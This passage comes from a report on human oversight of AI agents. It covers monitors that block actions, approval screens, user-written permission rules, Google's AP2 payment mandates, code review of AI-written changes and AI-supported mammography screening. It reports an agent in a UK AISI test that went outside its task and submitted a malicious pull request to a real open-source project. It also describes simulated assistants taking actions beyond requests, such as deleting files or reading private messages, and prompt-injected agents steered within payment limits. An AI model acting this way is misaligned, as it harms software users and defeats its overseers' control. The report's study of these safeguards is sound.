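The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small language models in simulated tasks, blocking violations and unknown cases. In 120 runs under attack, blocking reduced the number in which the model carried out unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed 4 fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

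These results depend on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, the monitor flagged 63.8 per cent of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknown cases reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest that software should decide the clear cases and send the unknown ones to the user, explaining what evidence is missing. They have not tested how well people would decide those cases.

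### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong conclusion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose standard display is a long list of steps, summaries and screenshots. In an early trial, one participant read in this list that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

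The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to check the agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new display and 72.9 per cent with the standard one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes it.

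The checklist may have contributed to the problem. The researchers based it on the agent's reasoning, so it showed a green tick if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. The organised approval screen avoids this error because its information comes from a separate record. Its users' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' did. But the screen's users never saw a false statement of effects, and Hossain and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether people would notice one.

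### The standing-rules experiment

Standing rules could spare users many of these decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks.

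The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the requests:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

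Yan compared three ways of handling these actions. In the first group, participants approved or denied each action. In the second, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

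| | Prompt for every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After adjustment, its rate of blocking them was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who saw every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the automated reviewer was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but they did not reliably save time over the single day once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

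Yan assigned the first participants at random and later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only. This could have biased the comparison, but the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants alone. Of these, people with standing rules blocked a share of excess actions that was 25.0 points lower than the share blocked by people who saw every action.

### Why the rules did not stop more

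Participants mostly used their rules to postpone decisions. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 excess actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which was about nine in ten of the excess actions that went ahead.

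In the private information category, both of the assistant's actions were excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with its work. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 excessive actions they were asked about. Their choice was still reasonable at the time, because they did not know what the assistant would try to do. In the other three categories, a "never" rule would also have blocked useful actions, such as booking the airport ride.

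Participants with standing rules approved 66.8 per cent of the excess actions they saw as prompts, compared with 40.3 per cent for people who saw every action and 46.1 per cent for people with the automated reviewer. The popularity of "ask" does not explain this higher approval rate. Selection could explain some of the gap, since people who chose "never" did not see the requests they would probably have refused. But it can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4 per cent of all excess actions, prompted or not, went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40.3 per cent when people saw every action. Yan's data are not enough to identify the cause.

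People were also the weak point in the group with the automated reviewer. The reviewer referred ten actions to participants, including all seven excess ones, and participants together approved 142 of the 308 excess actions they saw. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped every excess action, but also three actions the user needed, including the airport ride. Seven excess actions are too few to show much about how such a reviewer would perform on a wider range of requests.

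### Whether these approvals were mistakes

An action that goes beyond a request may still be welcome. Of the 34 people who saw every action, 30 approved the call to the airport, and some users may want travel insurance. But the airport call does not explain the difference between the groups. Without it, people who saw every action approved 32 per cent of excess actions, while people with standing rules approved 61 per cent of the excess actions they saw.

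Yan had also asked participants beforehand what they would want the assistant to do in similar situations. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the excess actions shown to participants as prompts matched a situation for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, and others may have approved without much thought. Having no real money or private data at stake may also have made them less careful. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

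Standing rules may be less reliable in a real product because software must first recognise which actions each rule covers. Yan's experiment used categories that the researcher had checked in advance. In a separate test, a language model sorted software tools into categories from their descriptions. It missed 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others.

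Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from repeated approvals and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. For example, it could offer to send messages to one familiar recipient automatically and keep asking about new recipients. Narrow rules suit payments well because a user can name a shop, a product and a price.

### Signing for a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Existing payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent makes the purchase, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the customer agreed. AP2 provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed documents that reveal any later tampering. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

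AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore reviews each mandate on a "trusted surface" that no language model controls, such as a digital wallet or a web browser, and then confirms it, for example with a fingerprint.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, what the user signs depends on whether they are present for the purchase. If they are, the purchase goes through an approval gate. The agent fills a shopping cart and the merchant signs the final version. The user then sees the exact items and price and signs a "closed" checkout mandate and a "closed" payment mandate, which apply only to that purchase.

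If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits on a future purchase. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the closed mandates itself. The open mandates name the agent's digital key, so another agent cannot use them. An open mandate works like a standing rule, except that outside companies check whether the purchase follows it.

AP2's documentation gives the example of buying limited-edition gold shoes in women's size 9. The open mandates allow one pair from one named merchant for no more than $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199, so the purchase can go ahead. The checks would reject a second pair, a different merchant or a price of $201.

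A mandate can also limit:

- the card or account that the agent may use
- the dates on which it may pay
- how often it may repeat a purchase
- the total it may spend across repeated purchases

Several companies check these limits. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the contents of the cart. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet holding the user's card details, checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment token, and the card network may check the mandate too. The merchant's payment processor then confirms that the token belongs to this purchase. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable software to carry out these checks, so an agent cannot get past them by persuasion.

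A company must not treat the mandate as valid for a purchase if its software does not recognise a limit it receives, or if it cannot tell whether the purchase meets a limit. It can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart. This escalates the purchase to the user without relying on the agent to notice its own mistake.

### What a mandate cannot check

Some requests are hard to turn into limits. An earlier version of AP2 describes a user who wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. Software can easily check the price, but "as close as possible" depends on which seats are available and how much more the user would pay for a better view. The merchant could ask the user to choose among three seating options or sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. In version 0.2, the standard limits cover details such as items, merchants, amounts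 and dates. Developers can add other kinds but must define exactly how software should check them.

A manipulated agent can also make a bad purchase within the limits. If the user allows any of several products up to $200, an attacker may be able to steer the agent towards the worst one. AP2 limits the damage but does not prevent this. An agent might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 version 0.2 forbids it from presenting the mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, and payment companies may refuse duplicates.

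The user can also sign the wrong mandate. The agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of the request, so if that interpretation is wrong, the user has to notice the error before signing. The results for approval screens suggest that users may miss it. A short list of items and prices is probably easier to check than a log of an assistant's actions, but researchers would need to measure how often people catch mistakes in it.

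AP2 also covers only purchases, so it would not have stopped the assistant from sending the raw invoice rows to the auditor. Its documentation suggests that other kinds of action could use the same authorisation model in future, but someone would have to define suitable limits for messages and files.

### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

AP2 does not specify who bears the cost of a disputed charge. Version 0.2 explains how to verify mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and the companies saw, but leaves the handling of disputes to others. The earlier version says that each payment network will set its own liability terms and includes a non-binding guide to common disputes.

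Suppose a user asks for red shoes and the agent chooses blue ones. If the user signed the final cart, the signature is evidence that they approved the blue shoes, even if they did not notice the colour. If the agent bought the shoes while the user was away, the card network or another adjudicator can compare the purchase with the limits in the mandate the user signed. A mandate that allowed only red shoes would support the user's complaint, while one that allowed either colour would support the merchant.

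Careless approval could therefore cost the user money as well as let the wrong purchase through. The same evidence protects merchants from customers who approve a purchase and later claim it was fraudulent. The earlier version of AP2 says responsibility should usually fall on a user, merchant or card issuer, except when a crucial decision by the agent was wrong. It does not say how an agent would pay, so in practice a network would still have to assign the loss to a person or company.

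### AP2 in late 2026

AP2 is still under development. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is developing the payment specifications. The group is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework as starting points, so the final rules may differ from version 0.2.

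Google's sample programs for AP2 use simulated payment providers, and the documentation describes fully delegated purchases as a near-future use. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026) that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who was behind an agent's transaction.

Other organisations are working on the same problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicted that no single protocol would win. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make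 agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported that the three companies are trying to make their protocols work together.

Consumers are already shopping through agents, although the industry has not yet settled these standards. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) reports that Meta described shopping as the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging more than $200.

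## Review of AI-written code before it goes live

Claude Code's auto mode leaves review of most file edits until the code is finished. That review usually happens in a pull request, before the changes are merged into the project's main version.

A developer or an agent prepares the changes in a separate copy of the code and opens a request to merge them, which shows every line that would be added or removed. Automated tests run on the new version. A reviewer, usually another developer, then reads the changes and approves them, rejects them or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges the changes into the main version, and the company releases it to users.

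If a project requires approval before the merge, the pull request is an approval gate. The reviewer judges finished work instead of one command at a time, and can run the program, compare it with the original request and take an hour if necessary. Reviewers may pay closer attention here, since Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions. But a pull request covers only the code. If the agent deleted a backup or leaked a password while writing it, the reviewer is too late to prevent the damage and may see no sign of it.

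### An experiment with 36 programmers

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study from October, tested how well people check code that an agent has finished. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked a tool's work closely at first and stopped once it had done well.

The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skill as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent whose first attempt was controlled by the researchers. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them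 that the checks covered only basic functions.

One task was to calculate what club members owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's defective version also ignored refunds but still passed the checks.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. The rate varied widely between tasks, so a different selection of defects could have produced a much higher or lower overall figure. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one fixed a timetable program that was meant to merge only overlapping classes but also merged back-to-back ones.

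People who missed a defect were usually confident that their code was right, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent). Average confidence was only slightly higher for resolved defects than for missed ones, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the experiment and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. A company that asked reviewers how sure they were would learn little about which code needed another review.

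Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they resolved. Participants could apparently tell when they had checked more carefully than usual, but they couldn't tell whether they had checked carefully enough to catch the defect.

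Unlike in an ordinary pull request, participants in the experiment had asked for the code themselves, no second person reviewed it, and nothing depended on the result. One participant said they would have checked a high-stakes task more carefully. But the programs were short, and four of every six contained a defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would at work. Dissanayake and colleagues give no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often participants "corrected" code that was already right.

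### Tests that can expose a defect

Few of the misses came from people who did no checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent about it. The researchers traced where each of the 43 unsuccessful reviews broke down:

| Where the review broke down | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
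| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Participants who produced evidence of the defect resolved it in 26 of 35 cases. They resolved only two other defects, both without a targeted test. The hard part was finding a test that could fail. In the billing task, a test with a cancelled charge would have looked sensible but shown nothing wrong. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

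The people who thought of the right tests may have been better programmers, or may already have suspected the problem, so we can't conclude that reviewers would fix three-quarters of defects if they were given those tests.

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues think this can work if the user understands what the tests cover. But an agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its test, so the faulty code passes. A test is more useful when it is based on the original requirements. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, although the task required the program to treat them alike. When the participant tested a mix, the program failed.

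The researchers suggest that coding tools could show which requirements no test has covered. They did not build or test such a tool.

### Time and recent failures

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent correcting the code, so the figures overstate how much longer the successful reviewers spent examining the code.

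More time also did not help much when people looked in the wrong place. The timetable task took 8.7 minutes on average, and only one person in 12 succeeded. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes. A rule requiring reviewers to spend at least ten minutes on each change would give them time to check carefully but no guidance on what to check.

Participants spent more of the task not typing when they resolved the defect (62 per cent) than when they missed it (about 43 per cent), as one would expect if they were stopping to read and think. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished good reviews from bad ones.

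Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. Participants had resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this, and they resolved 18 of 35 afterwards. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may learning that the tasks contained traps. Still, the result is a reasonable argument for telling reviewers what they missed, since in ordinary work a developer may not hear about a missed defect until months later, if at all.

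In the same study, a visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50 per cent). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9 per cent).

The second figure comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure resolved about 39 per cent, so if the failure's effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Chance probably exaggerated the drop. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive and want larger studies.

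### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In the experiment, beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. These results give some support to having a senior engineer approve AI-assisted code, which Amazon reportedly began to require in March 2026.

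Amazon's shopping site and app had failed for nearly six hours early that month, and customers could not pay or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty "software code deployment". The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the underlying systems, said in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents.

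According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon denied the reports of new approval requirements, specifically that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It confirmed the outages and the meeting, which it described as routine. It also confirmed that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but it said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

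The evidence for the sign-off rule is therefore a newspaper's account of an internal note, and the company disputes that account. There is somewhat more evidence for a wider, temporary slowdown, because two other news outlets also quoted Treadwell's plan to add "controlled friction" to important changes. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says the plan covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Amazon has not published figures showing whether either measure reduced outages.

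According to Amazon's account, a rule limited to AI-written code would not have prevented the incident with the wiki. A rule covering all AI-assisted work might have prevented it, but only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also said its systems had allowed one team's error to spread further than it should have. Limiting how much of the site a single change can affect would reduce the damage when a reviewer misses a bad change.

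Senior review also takes a lot of time. NDTV reports that AI let Amazon's engineers ship more code and that this caused problems in the usual review process. If a few senior engineers have to approve all of it, each change gets less of their time. Their knowledge of the system may also fade as agents write more of it.

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that people who keep approving agents' actions start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that he compared them to nurses who hear too many false alarms. He offered no measurements to support this judgement, and it may apply less to code review because pull requests are less frequent than permission prompts.

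Brandwine prefers to hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does, with logs that record which agent acted and for whom. That responsibility gives the person a reason to check the work, but it does not help them find a defect in code they do not understand. One participant in the laboratory study admitted accepting such code because the tests passed.

Counting approvals would not show whether senior review works. In an October memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews deeply flawed because they are disconnected from what matters. Terkowitz recommends measuring long-term outcomes instead, but acknowledges that these are slow to appear and hard to attribute to one cause. For code review, a useful outcome to measure would be the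 number of serious defects that reviewers approved and users later encountered.

### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

Human review stopped a harmful change in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the test and submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some of Anthropic's safety filters, so the incident does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

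An outsider helped the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned that the code was malicious but began to doubt his conclusion during the discussion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

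Demir's test gave him evidence that did not depend on what the request's author had told him. He could run it because the project was public and he was willing to spend the time. Outsiders cannot test a company's private code this way, so its assigned reviewers need enough time and an isolated environment to run changes.

One refusal cannot show how often reviewers catch malicious changes. This case became public because AISI investigated its own test, but a malicious change that a maintainer approves may go unnoticed for a long time. Reviewers may also be more suspicious of code from an unknown contributor than of code from a colleague's agent.

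AISI credited human judgement, ordinary good practice and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes, but concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Nobody at the institute was watching the agent live, and general security monitoring detected its actions only afterwards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents. AISI is now tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring that can block an agent's action before it reaches anyone outside.

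## Breast-cancer screening with reading effort assigned by a machine's risk score

Breast-cancer screening has a longer history of human review than AI-written code does, and better data on what reviewers miss. Radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall women for further tests if something looks suspicious. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. More than 99 per cent of women screened have no cancer, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. A cancer the radiologists miss often comes to light later, and a cancer registry records it.

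Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Software that gives each mammogram a risk score lets a programme reserve the second reading for the cases most likely to be cancer. This is a form of escalation, except that a person still looks at every case.

### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this arrangement in south-west Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

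In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 3,800 mammograms, or 7.2 per cent, received the top score.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots in the image, but the marks stayed hidden until radiologists turned them on, which they were told to do only at the end of their own reading. For roughly the top 1 per cent of scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

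Sixteen radiologists took part. Each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the better readers were unlikely to end up mostly in one group. The radiologists knew, however, which group they were reading.

### Results of the trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with counts from Hernström and colleagues and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's press release.

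| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group, and screening caught a larger share of the cancers. The false alarm rate was about 1.5 per cent in both groups.

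Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which was their aim, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release nevertheless describes the difference as a reduction.

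AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The groups were assigned at random, so both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have come to light within two years otherwise. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

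Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring because these are the cancers most likely to be harmless. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

### What the trial did not test

The trial's AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks on the images and the instruction about the highest scores. Because the trial tested these differences together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the results.

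The trial also does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. They did overrule it, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women with the very highest scores despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final decision, because overruling the AI kept false alarms low.

When the AI scores a cancer too low, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and does so with a score indicating that the woman is probably healthy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms from Norway's screening programme, gives an idea of how common this might be. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers.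 Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms that scored lower.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists correct an AI's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave participants a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

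| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in RSNA's report on the study.

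The size of the drop does not carry over to a clinic. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, nearly a third of them in the main test were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare radiologists' results with good and bad advice, so the gap includes the help they got from correct suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS rating does not always change whether a woman is recalled.

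### Later experiments with commercial software

Researchers have since run similar tests with real AI products. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

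The AI had also flagged 14 healthy women, but readers' false alarm rate for these women fell from 79 per cent without AI to 61 per cent with it. If readers had simply followed the flags, the rate should have risen. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them despite the flags. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report on the full study, shows one healthy woman whose mammogram had three flags, with scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and two did with it.

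Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When radiologists read the set again with AI, their catch rate fell from 81 to 75 per cent and their false alarm rate from 33 to 14 per cent. After seeing the AI's result, readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear, 57 of them wrongly, and were most likely to dismiss subtle signs of cancer. They changed only six assessments from clear to suspicious.

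Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that researchers call automation bias. Radiologists may move towards the AI's threshold for recalling someone, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. They may also rely on the AI so much that they make more errors of both kinds. The results of both later experiments look more like a change of threshold, but the reading with AI always came second, so repeating the task could explain some of the change.

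Readers can also be too ready to reject the AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two NHS readers with AI and asked people to settle disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. According to the summary on cancer.fr, a French cancer website, the arbitrators overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls, but also some recalls of women who later turned out to have cancer.

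In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed 1,345 extra cases that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flagged cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used. A flag gives a radiologist a particular place to check against other evidence, which the radiologist doesn't have when the AI misses a cancer.

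Experience may protect people from an AI's errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. A study with so few readers does not overturn the result from Dratsch and colleagues.

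There is less evidence on whether training helps. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

### Why people miss rare cancers

Cancer was far more common in these experiments than in ordinary screening. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

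Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect among specialists at a US hospital. They took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and records, and mixed them into the normal workload over nine months. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and none of the radiologists reported noticing them.

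Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a laboratory session. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, whereas radiologists had missed 30 per cent of the same cancers in the normal workload. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to someone looking for them.

The two settings differed in other ways, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. A fair test would need either thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory or so many planted cancers in the clinic that the radiologists would notice the excess.

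Tiredness and wandering attention only partly explain why people miss targets more often when they are rare. In earlier laboratory experiments, this happened even when people could look for as long as they wanted and had to answer before moving on. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something, and an approval gate does not remove this tendency.

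### What a richer mix of cases can do

Sorting mammograms by risk score changes how common cancer is in each group that radiologists read. If MASAI's cancers followed the Norwegian pattern, about 1 in 13 mammograms with the top score contained a cancer that screening found, compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the rest. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly for this reason, hoping for a "beneficial bias" in which readers would miss fewer cancers among high-risk women and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women.

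The drawback is that radiologists may miss more of the cancers in the low-risk group. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 100 cancers, and radiologists catch 70 of them when the cases are mixed together. Now suppose the software moves some mammograms to a high-risk list, and radiologists catch 80 per cent of the cancers on that list but only 50 per cent of the rest. If the list contains 90 of the cancers, they catch 72 there and 5 elsewhere, or 77 in total. If it contains only 60, they catch 48 and 20, or 68 in total. With these invented rates, the arrangement helps only if the software puts more than two-thirds of the cancers on the high-risk list.

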